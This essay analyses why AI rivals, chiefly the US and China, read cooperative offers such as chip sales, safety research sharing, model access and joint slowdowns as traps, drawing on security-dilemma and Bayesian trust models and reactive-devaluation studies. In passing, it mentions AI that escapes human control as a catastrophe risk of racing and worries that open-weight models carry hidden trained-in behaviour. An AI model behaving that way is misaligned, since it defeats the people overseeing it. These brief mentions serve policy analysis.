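# Why cooperative offers between AI rivals are read as traps

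## What do AI rivals offer each other, and what do they fear?

In April 2025 the United States government stopped Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most of the world's advanced AI, from selling its H20 chip to China. Three months later it reversed the decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*. Chinese officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

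*Rivals* are states or companies that compete in AI and could be harmed if a competitor gets ahead. They fairly often make each other *cooperative offers*, which are proposals presented as good for both sides, such as a sale of chips or an agreement to slow down together. The side that receives an offer wonders what it would lose by accepting, and sometimes concludes that the offer is a *trap*, meant to weaken whoever accepts.

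### The rivals and what they compete for

The main rivals are the United States and China. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. All of them are trying to build *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies in the same country are also rivals for customers, researchers and chips, and an offer from one to another can raise the same doubts as an offer between governments.

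In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the legal scholar Werbach (2025) writes that the Trump administration treats AI as a race with a finish line, while official Chinese documents present it more as an engine of economic growth in which China should take the lead. AI already helps to build the next generation of AI. By late 2026 the argument in Washington had narrowed to whether the first country whose models build their successors with no human help would take a permanent lead or gain only gradually. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* centres on this question. If the gains are gradual, a government that accepts a bad deal from its rival can notice and recover, but if the first to arrive wins outright, that government may get no second chance, so far more suspicion is reasonable.

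The American lead is widest in *compute*, the computing power for training and running models, which comes mainly from advanced chips. Washington protects this lead with *export controls*, government limits on selling these chips and the machines that make them abroad. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 the United States will have about seven times the compute available to Chinese firms if Washington takes a commercial approach to China, and twelve times if it enforces strict controls.

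Chinese models are closer to American ones than those ratios would suggest, though the size of the gap depends on the source and the ability measured. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a British and American evaluation in July gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 percent on the ability to carry out cyberattacks, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. Part of the closeness may come from *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It gives a developer some of a stronger model's abilities without the full cost of creating them.

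In November 2026 the US restricted one of China's main routes to compute. Chinese companies had legally drawn as much as a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, most notably Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). A new Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On the same day, President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, and the two agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,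 Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, but a Chinese official might find it harder to separate them.

### Four kinds of offer

**Chips** are the most concrete thing one rival can offer another. Selling them gives up part of the seller's lead, because a chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train a competitor's frontier model or serve its army. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that American makers had asked to sell. These were Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H20, and a comparable chip from AMD. Huamani and Rugaber (2026) report in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for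 Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

Approval only permits a sale, however, and Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders. A buyer has reason to hesitate because the seller may cut off supply later, the hardware may contain a hidden way to track or disable it, and each foreign chip a company buys is an order that a domestic chipmaker loses.

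**Safety research** covers methods of testing models, keeping them under human control, and warning others when something goes wrong. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing this knowledge carries some risk for the giver. A good test of whether a model can break into a computer network also teaches the recipient how to get a model to do it, and an alert about an accident shows a rival where the sender's systems fail. Werbach observes that many of the dangerous uses of frontier AI have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up. The recipient may suspect that a visiting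 expert's questions are meant to find out how far its own laboratories have got, or that a frightening result was shared to make it hesitate.

**Model access** comes in two forms with very different risks. In the first, a developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers send it requests through an interface called an API. The developer risks distillation and may end up helping hackers, but it can watch for abuse and shut accounts. The customer's worry is that the developer sees its requests, and that the developer or its government can end the service. By June 2026 the US Commerce Department had issued a notice treating API access to certain AI models as a "release" under export-control law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that in three earlier advisory opinions, the latest from 2014, the department had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

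The other form is the *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. The giver permanently loses control of the model, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The receiver no longer has to fear being cut off, but it may still fear that the developer has trained hidden behaviour into the model, or that the receiver's own industry will come to rely on the developer for the next version. According to Werbach, the big Chinese developers were releasing their best models this way in late 2025, while American laboratories mostly released weaker ones.

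Who loses more from **a joint slowdown** depends on its terms. A freeze on everyone's largest training runs keeps the leader ahead, while a pause by the leader alone lets the follower catch up. Both sides will worry that the other is continuing in secret.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for speed limits on frontier AI development because he thinks the technology is dangerous. Rhodium Group attributes to Anthropic, and to many advocates of strict controls, the view that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and that tighter chip controls are the way to ensure this. The argument may be sincere, but from Beijing's perspective, the people asking for restraint also want to take away China's compute. Some people there probably suspect that the call for restraint is a way to hold China back.

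### Four kinds of trap

*Dependence* is the trap that people advocate most openly. The supplier sells at a fair price, the customer builds its software and habits around the product, and the customer's own industry shrinks for lack of orders. The supplier can then threaten to cut off sales. Some Americans recommend selling chips to China for this reason. Rhodium Group reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others on his side of the debate have argued that tighter export controls would waste an opportunity to keep China dependent on US compute.

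The same analysis suggests how much China would gain by depending on American chips. If China's own chip production grows well, the American advantage in compute in 2030 is about threefold if Washington takes the commercial approach and fivefold if it enforces strict controls, a modest difference. If Chinese production grows badly, the advantage is fivefold under the commercial approach and seventeenfold under strict controls. American chips therefore matter most to China when it has little to replace them with, which is also when Washington could do the most damage by withdrawing them. This gives Beijing some reason to accept worse chips now in order to build its own industry. The November 2026 rule, which extended to computing power that Chinese companies had been renting legally, has probably strengthened that argument.

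*Intelligence gathering* means using the cooperation to learn what the other side would rather hide. Either side can do it, since a buyer learns about a product and a seller learns about its customers. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. Huang resigned within days at the board's request but returned to Nvidia before the end of the month. Whether or not the suspicion was correct, the case shows how quickly ordinary commerce between rivals can begin to look like espionage.

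A rival may also try to *lull* the other side into slowing down by signing a pause, or merely talking warmly about one, while it keeps working. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026 but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reluctance makes sense for someone who expects the other side to keep working.

*Binding* works through rules. A government proposes a standard, a testing regime or a treaty that sounds neutral but favors its own companies or forbids something only its rival needs to do. Each government sees this in the other's proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that many in China regard the American-led framework for AI as an exclusive club whose talk of security hides an intention to contain China. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges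 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi urged coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology.

An offer can do harm without being a trap, because a trap requires intent. A Chinese company that comes to depend on American chips because they are good is vulnerable even if nobody in Washington planned it. Intent is hard to establish when the people behind an offer want different things. Nvidia wanted revenue from the H20, some American officials wanted leverage, and others would have preferred no sale at all, so there was no single American intention for Chinese officials to identify.

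### Sincerity and suspicion

Theorists of international politics simplify this by supposing two types of rival. A *security seeker* would cooperate if it were sure the other side would too. For example, a laboratory might be willing to delay a risky model if it knew its competitor was delaying as well. An *exploiter* would use the other side's cooperation to gain an advantage, like a laboratory that signs an agreement to delay but trains its model in a data centre hidden from inspectors. Real governments are mixtures of the two, and they change with elections and advisers. The simplification is still useful because most of the difficulty comes from rivals not knowing which type they face.

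Two rivals that seek only security can still frighten each other. The political theorist John Herz called this the *security dilemma*, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. For example, Washington restricts chip exports because it fears Chinese military AI, Beijing invests heavily in its own chips because it fears being cut off, and each takes the other's precaution as proof of hostile plans.

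Rivals cannot easily talk their way out of this problem. A statement that sincere and insincere parties can make equally easily is *cheap talk*. Both governments can say "We want AI to remain under human control", whatever they intend. A *costly signal* is an action that an insincere party would lose too much by taking, so taking it is evidence of sincerity. A company sends one when it lets a competitor's engineers verify that its largest training cluster is idle, because a company that meant to cheat would need the cluster. The action has to hurt an insincere party more than a sincere one, so spending money is not enough, since a rich party can do that whether or not it is sincere.

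When one side calls an offer a trap, it may be right, and refusing is then prudent. But if the offer came from a security seeker, the suspicion is mistaken and both sides lose what they could have gained by cooperating. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao warns that where trust is low, rivals can see even well-meant proposals as competitive moves.

Or a government may not much believe the suspicion it voices, though its refusal looks the same from outside as one based on real fear. It can call an offer a trap to get better terms, to give its own chipmakers a protected market, or to avoid looking weak at home. Xiao notes that talk of a race makes it hard for politicians to pursue cooperation without appearing to concede something.

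A change of circumstances sometimes helps show whether a rival's stated fear is real. In July 2026 Beijing prepared to let Chinese companies buy a limited number of H200 chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training models, and that self-sufficiency remained the goal. Beijing may never have feared the chips as much as it had let on, or it may equally have feared dependence all along and judged that limited, temporary purchases were safe.

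## When is suspicion of a friendly offer rational?

A government usually has to answer a rival's offer before it can find out what the rival intends. Whether it should refuse depends on how much it would lose if the offer were a trap, and on how likely that is. A one-in-ten chance of a trap may justify refusing a joint slowdown if a government that was cheated could never catch up, but not refusing a shipment of chips that the buyer could do without. Political scientists have studied the size of the loss mainly through military technology, and the likelihood of a trap through mathematical models of trust.

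### What a mistake would cost

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with a story from Rousseau. Hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he eats the rabbit and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so none gains by leaving while the others stay, but each will leave if he expects someone else to. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, or a *trust dilemma*. It differs from the better-known *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Two players who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma will both cheat, however well they understand each other, but two players in a stag hunt may cooperate if they trust each other enough.

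In Jervis's view, the strongest source of suspicion is the harm a state would suffer by cooperating alone. A hunter who will starve tonight may leave the stag hunt to catch a rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed one can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it would still have time to stop an aggressor after his intentions became clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait that long, so both policies were reasonable. Americans had a similar argument about whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Today's argument in Washington over whether the first country with self-improving AI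 would win for good is also about how much margin for error a country has.

Two features of the available weapons affect that margin. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether taking the other side's territory is easier than holding one's own. If defence has it, a state that trusted the wrong rival can usually recover, and it can answer a rival's build-up late and cheaply. The second is whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state that only wants safety can build fortifications without frightening its neighbours, who can infer from its choice of weapons what sort of state it is.

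Jervis combines the two into four possible worlds. In the worst, offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, so security seekers have to arm and act like aggressors and nobody can tell them apart. Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because its leaders believed that an attack would win quickly. They were wrong, because machine guns and trenches favoured the defence, but they had already acted on the belief. Where weapons look alike but defence is stronger, which he thinks describes most of history, security seekers can generally coexist. Where offence is stronger but its weapons are recognisable, an attack may succeed, though the victim gets some warning. The safest world has strong defences and recognisable weapons.

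### Where AI falls

Nobody knows yet whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer probably differs from one use to another. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats the balance in cybersecurity as unknown, but gives attackers the advantage in stealing AI models. It puts AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would hold off the best-resourced state hackers.

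Another worry is that AI could make it easier to find the other side's nuclear missiles and submarines. Jervis regarded missile submarines as a nearly ideal defensive weapon because their missiles can punish an attack but are of little use for destroying other submarines. He thought effective submarine-hunting would undermine this defense. A country that built AI to protect its shipping could end up threatening its rival's ability to retaliate, and would have trouble proving that it had not meant to.

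The largest uncertainty is whether AI could give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. If so, AI would favour the side that moves first more than almost any earlier weapon did. But if each generation of models is only somewhat better than the last, a country one generation behind can still defend itself. The ease of theft also makes any lead harder to keep, so a country that falls behind has less to fear.

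AI does badly on Jervis's other variable, whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. He defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's land, such as a fort. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's network, and it runs equally well in either country. Quantity is not much of a clue either. In 1939 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, reasoned that Germany already had more arms than its defence could require, and asked what the rest were for. An American official can't reason this way about Chinese data centres, because commercial demand could explain almost any number of them.

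A few measures are closer to purely defensive, as forts are. Protecting a model against theft threatens nobody directly, and neither does a telephone line for reporting accidents. But defensive equipment can support an offensive plan. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles that could only hit planes that came within range, and a laboratory that no longer fears theft can race with less worry.

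People who expect AI to confer a decisive advantage are therefore likely to see it as closest to the worst of the four worlds, while people who don't are likely to see it as closer to the ordinary, manageable one. Two officials who agree completely about Beijing's or Washington's intentions could still disagree about an offer because they expect the technology to develop differently.

### How an offer should change a belief

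*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) addresses how likely a trap is, and Kydd developed the account in a 2005 book. In the version in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), each side is either a security seeker, with the preferences of a stag hunt player, or an exploiter, with those of a prisoner's dilemma player. Each side knows only its own type. *Trust* is the probability one side gives to the other being a security seeker.

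The receiver starts with some level of trust, its *prior*, that the rival is a security seeker and not an exploiter. When the rival makes an offer, the receiver estimates how often each type would make such an offer and revises its trust by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. It accepts if its revised trust is above a threshold, which depends on what it could gain and lose.

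Let p be the probability a government assigns to its rival being a security seeker rather than an exploiter. Suppose accepting an offer yields 3 if the rival is a security seeker and −5 if it is an exploiter, while refusing yields 0. The expected value of accepting is then 3p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 5/8, or 0.625. If p is 0.3, the expected value is −2.6, so the government should refuse unless the offer itself is strong enough evidence to raise p above 0.625.

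Suppose security seekers make this kind of offer with probability 0.8 and exploiters with probability 0.6. The probability that the rival is a security seeker and makes the offer is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that it is an exploiter and makes the offer is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Trust after the offer is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or about 0.36. The table compares this with two other offers.

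| Kind of offer | Probability that a security seeker makes it | Probability that an exploiter makes it | Trust after the offer | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap for both types | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −2.1 |
| Costly for an exploiter | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | +1.2 |
| Attractive to an exploiter | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.21 | −3.3 |

Security seekers make the first offer readily, so it is sincere more often than its reception suggests. It fails to convince because exploiters can make it almost as easily. A polite invitation to a safety conference is probably an offer of this kind. The second offer changes the government's decision only because exploiters rarely make it.

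The third offer rightly makes the government more suspicious. Some offers, such as a discount on something the buyer will soon find hard to replace, suit an exploiter better than anyone else. Public arguments for keeping China dependent on American chips give Beijing some reason to see chip sales this way. A security seeker might also want to sell chips for the money, but the offer is hardly evidence that Washington is one.

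With a prior of 0.3, this government should accept an offer only if it is nearly four times as likely to come from a security seeker as from an exploiter. If its prior had been 0.6, the first offer would have been enough, because it would have raised trust to 0.67. Two officials can therefore both reason well and still disagree about whether to accept an offer, because they judge the rival's past behavior differently.

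The threshold also depends on the possible loss. If the loss from trusting an exploiter were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.25, and the government should accept at its original level of trust, without any evidence of good faith. If the loss were 50, as it might be for someone who expects the winner of the race to dominate everyone else, the threshold would be 0.94. A rival that wants its offer accepted can therefore reduce the possible loss instead of the suspicion. Jervis recalls that some American analysts around 1960 wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles better, because they thought a less vulnerable rival would be calmer.

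He also recommends splitting one large deal into many small ones. Each side can then check that the other has kept its word, loses little if it hasn't, and would give up more in future business than it could gain by cheating once. Small deals can make even an exploiter keep its promises for as long as it wants the business to continue. They don't necessarily produce trust, so the receiver should still be careful if the next deal is much larger.

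A refusal is evidence too, and the side that made the offer often reads too much into it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection would have proved aggressive intent. But a frightened security seeker will object just as an exploiter will, so an objection should change the other side's belief very little. Jervis also warns of the opposite error. British leaders who blamed the First World War partly on mutual fear were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Whether such mistakes last may depend on who knows about them. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) distinguishes public misperceptions, which eventually give way to cooperation, from private ones, which can leave two sides stuck in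 conflict.

### Offers an exploiter would not make

Game theorists call an offer that only one type would make a *separating signal*. A security seeker gains a partner if it is believed, and an exploiter gains a victim. The signal separates them if sending it means giving up more than the exploiter would gain but less than the security seeker would gain.

Offering money often fails this test. If the exploiter would gain more from being believed than the security seeker would, any sum large enough to deter the exploiter would already have deterred the security seeker. Giving up a chance to take advantage of the other side works better, because a security seeker did not want that chance anyway. In Kydd's terms, trustworthy actors must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

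In his model, the two sides meet twice, first over something small and then over the main issue. In the version that Yoder and Haynes use, a security seeker gets 2 in the main round if both sides cooperate and 1 if it cheats a partner who cooperates. An exploiter gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it cheats a cooperating partner. Either type loses 1 if it cooperates and its partner cheats, and gets 0 if both cheat. The first-round payoffs are the same, multiplied by a number a that represents the stakes of that round relative to the main one.

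An exploiter who acts friendly in the first round gives up a, whatever the other side does, in the hope of cheating a trusting partner in the main round and collecting 2. If t is the initial level of trust on both sides, the expected gain is 2t, so pretending is not worthwhile when a is greater than 2t. A security seeker who cooperates in the first round gains a if the other side is also a security seeker and loses a if it is not. When t is below one half, the average loss is a(1 − 2t), which is less than the exploiter gives up, and the security seeker can also expect to gain 2t in the main round. So when a is between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t), a security seeker cooperates in the first round and an exploiter does not.

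With trust at 0.3, the first round can be worth anything from 0.6 to 1.5 times the main one. With trust at 0.1, it has to be worth between 0.2 and 0.25 times the main one. It can be smaller because an exploiter has little hope of fooling such a wary partner, so even a modest sacrifice deters it. Small concessions fail when the gain from deceiving someone is large by comparison.

Kydd concludes that two security seekers can always find signals that will reassure each other, however little they trust each other at the start. This is arithmetically correct, but the range of signals that work gets very narrow when trust is low. For example, two governments that plan for a trust level of 0.1 might settle on a first step worth 0.22, but if trust is really 0.15, an exploiter would match that step too.

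### Can a convincing concession be safe?

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a concession large enough to reassure a rival may leave a state vulnerable. This remains a problem when defence has the advantage, because every state then adopts defensive forces, including states with bad intentions. Having such forces therefore does not show good motives, and a state must concede a great deal to show them. He finds that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if offence and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

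AI does not obviously meet either condition. By halting alone, the leading country would reveal a lot about its intentions to its rival, but it might also lose its lead. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) goes further and argues that great powers always face the security dilemma, and that it almost always makes them compete.

Glaser is more hopeful. He is a defensive realist, meaning he thinks states can often get security without trying to dominate. Yoder and Haynes group him with scholars who argue that an uncertain state may run less risk by trying cooperation than by competing, since competing guarantees hostility with a rival that might have been friendly. A state can show good intentions by cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand, or buying mainly defensive equipment, because an expansionist state would give up more by doing these things than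 a contented one would.

Glaser's argument changes the result of the worked example, which valued refusal at 0, as if a government could decline an offer and carry on as before. If refusing leads to an arms race worth −2 to the government, the trust needed to accept falls from 0.625 to 0.375. The offer that raised trust to 0.36 would then fall just short of being worth accepting. Montgomery's objection is strongest for a large step that nobody can reverse, like a long halt by the leader alone. Glaser's view fits better where a step is limited and continued rivalry is itself dangerous. Whether a step in AI is limited enough and would still put off a deceiver depends on the particular signal.

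Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired the players at random, secretly made each one a security seeker or an exploiter, and told everyone the odds of meeting each type. The pairs then played the two rounds for small sums of money. Security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest first-round stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Cooperation at higher stakes was therefore better evidence that a player was a security seeker, and players trusted it more. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's model predicts.

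The players cooperated much less than the theory predicts, however. Even at intermediate stakes, when players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a security seeker, between 60 and 80 percent of pairs of security seekers ended in conflict. The players were students playing for a dollar or so, and a government with intelligence agencies might do better. But the experiment gave the theory favourable conditions, because players knew the exact odds and payoffs and saw clearly whether the other side had cooperated. Rivals in AI generally lack this information. Part of the shortfall may come from how people treat evidence about someone they distrust.

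### Is the AI race a trust dilemma?

This assumes that some rivals are security seekers. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma for everyone, both sides are exploiters in Kydd's sense, and their suspicion is correct, so no honest signal can reassure anyone. Several recent papers argue that the race is a trust dilemma instead, at least for governments that understand the dangers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Racing is better whatever the other country does. They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several separate catastrophes more likely, including AI that escapes human control and a war to stop a rival from winning. Racing is still each country's best choice after this change.

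They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as joint restraint. They argue that the winner may not get a decisive advantage, since rivals can steal its models, copy them by distillation or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. On those numbers, though, a country does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so a nervous government would still race unless it were certain of the other's restraint.

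In a true trust dilemma, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint. The same paper gives two reasons to assume this. A country that wins a reckless race may lose control of what it has built, and cooperation brings benefits such as shared methods for making AI safe. In the matrix below, racing alone is worth 2. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
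| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A knows what B will do, it should do the same. If A is unsure, it should hold back when it thinks the probability that B will hold back is above one half. Reassurance can now work, since evidence about B's intentions can change what A does. In the original prisoner's dilemma, even perfect evidence would have made no difference.

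The case for a joint pause depends mostly on the assumption that racing is dangerous even to the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically useful thinking. It assumes that a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and it allows the harm of catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. In a simplified case, victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, and a state that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, but has an even chance if both pause. The joint pause is then worth 0.5 to that state. Racing is worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm of catastrophe, so the state should prefer the joint pause only if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good.

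Someone who takes human extinction seriously will easily meet that threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent instead of 15 would need to think catastrophe is 49 times as bad as victory is good, and a leader who doubts the risk is real will race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited now but growing, and cite expert statements and opinion polls that show rising concern. Polls are weak evidence here, because the choice depends on what a few leaders believe.

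A country's type in the AI race may therefore have little to do with hostility. A government that wishes its rival no harm but thinks the danger is exaggerated has the preferences of an exploiter, and its rival is right to be wary of any pause it proposes. The gap between the two countries also matters. The temptation to sprint is strongest when they are nearly level, and Roussel and colleagues find that both are most likely to race then. Under other conditions in their model, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the follower, less afraid and seeing a chance to overtake, carries on. A leader offered a joint pause by a follower therefore has to judge how worried the follower really is.

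## Do people discount an offer because an enemy made it?

Under Bayes's rule, a government should ask how often a sincere rival and a deceiver would each make a given offer. Psychologists have studied how people judge an offer when its terms stay the same and only its author changes. In the late 1980s Constance Stillinger, Michael Epelbaum, Dacher Keltner and Lee Ross asked American pedestrians to judge a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and get rid of the rest over about fifteen years. They told some people that President Reagan had proposed it, some that a group of strategic analysts had, and some that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had.

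In 1986, Gorbachev proposed a nuclear disarmament plan with 2000 as the target year. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) reports that 90 percent of people who thought the plan was Reagan's said it would favour the United States or treat both sides evenly. The figure was 80 percent among those who thought it came from analysts and 44 percent among those who thought it was Gorbachev's.

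*Reactive devaluation* is the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. Loyalty to Reagan explains only a little of the gap in approval between the proposal credited to him and the same proposal credited to Gorbachev. Compared with crediting it to analysts, Reagan's name raised approval by 10 points, while Gorbachev's lowered it by 36.

People can also discount offers from opponents that are not enemy states. The same researchers studied students who wanted Stanford University to sell its shares in companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid. One compromise was to sell some shares immediately, and another was to sell all of them if apartheid had not ended by a deadline. Students saw each compromise as a smaller concession when they heard that the university was about to grant it.

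Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, ran a similar test in a conflict that their participants were living through. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they were told that Palestinians had written it. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a real Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. When told that a proposal came from Israel's dovish government, Arabs and Jewish hawks both thought it bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. Hawks can apparently distrust a dovish government at home much as they distrust the enemy. An American president who negotiates an AI agreement with Beijing could face the same distrust from hawks in Washington.

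### When the author is evidence

A person reasoning well could have answered as the pedestrians did. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, concedes that treating an adversary's support as bad news is "not necessarily irrational". Someone who doesn't know what a proposal is worth can learn something from who likes it. Gorbachev's generals had worked out what a world without nuclear weapons would mean for the Soviet Union, and a passer-by had no such analysis. The Soviet Union had more tanks in Europe than NATO did, so abolishing the weapons that offset them might have suited Moscow very well. A pedestrian who knew none of this could still have guessed that the offer gave Moscow some advantage of this kind.

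The fall from 80 to 44 percent therefore doesn't prove bias, because we don't know how large a discount Gorbachev's name deserved, and the survey couldn't measure it. The same objection applies to the Israeli results. Each community had reason to think that the other side's negotiators wrote plans to suit themselves, and hawks had reason to think that a dovish government would concede more than hawks wanted. Stanford's students could have reasoned that the university would choose whichever compromise required it to concede the least.

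The inference from "good for them" to "bad for us" is harder to defend. It is sound when the two sides are dividing something fixed, such as a strip of land, but not when both can gain, as they would from avoiding a nuclear war or an AI system that neither can control. Negotiation researchers call the mistaken belief that every gain must be someone else's loss the *fixed-pie* perception. The 2010 Israeli study found that people could overcome it once they understood that a lopsided agreement was unlikely to be carried out. If a reminder is enough to weaken the discount, at least part of it probably came from habit.

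*The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* studied how Israeli Jews judged a compromise that their own side, rather than the enemy, had offered. They rated it higher when a news report said that the Palestinians had rejected it. They may have taken the rejection as a sign that the compromise gave away less than they had feared. But a rejected compromise brings no agreement, so anyone who hoped for one should have valued it less. Some participants may simply have liked being generous without having to give anything up.

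Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people understand a proposal's terms differently depending on who wrote them. A reader can reasonably suspect that an adversary's vague clause hides something. But a reader who interprets every clause in the worst way because of the author, and then marks down the whole proposal for the same reason, has counted the author's identity twice. In the last section's example, an offer that suited exploiters lowered trust from 0.30 to 0.21. Counting that offer twice would lower trust to 0.14.

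Officials could guard against reactive devaluation by having someone judge the terms before learning who wrote them, and by deciding beforehand how much the author should matter. This would work for the text of a treaty or a procedure for reporting AI accidents. It would not work well for chips, because the buyer also depends on the government that controls the supply. An American chip and an identical chip from a neutral country are therefore different offers, and a Chinese official who values them differently isn't showing reactive devaluation.

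### A belief that no concession could change

A prior belief can be so strong that the details of an offer hardly matter. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, studied John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti assumed that leaders act on their image of a situation, which may not match reality. He scored several thousand judgements about the Soviet Union in Dulles's public statements, recording how hostile, strong and successful Dulles thought it was, and how good or bad overall.

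The hostility Dulles saw in the Soviet Union rose and fell over the years, but his overall opinion of the country hardly changed. When he thought Moscow had become less hostile, he also tended to think it had become weaker and less successful. He could explain a cut in the Soviet army, for example, as the result of economic difficulty. Political scientists came to call this an *inherent bad faith* model of the enemy. One practical consequence is that a leader who thinks pressure produced a concession will want to apply more.

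Dulles may have been right about any particular concession, since an exploiter does retreat when weakened. The problem is reading every concession this way. Under Bayes's rule, the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, must average out to the present one. Suppose trust is 0.3, and a friendly act and a hostile act are equally likely. If a friendly act would lower trust to 0.2, a hostile act must raise it to 0.4, which is absurd. It is more defensible to say that friendly acts prove nothing, because an exploiter under pressure performs them as often as a security seeker does. But then hostile acts prove nothing either, so someone who learns nothing from a concession by Moscow cannot treat a refusal to concede as confirmation of their distrust.

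Holsti's evidence is limited because Dulles was speaking in public, often to people he wanted to keep united and armed against the Soviet Union, and may have sounded more certain than he was. Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. With a delay that long, a sincere rival could give up or lose office before anyone believed it.

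### Hawks, doves and the same concession

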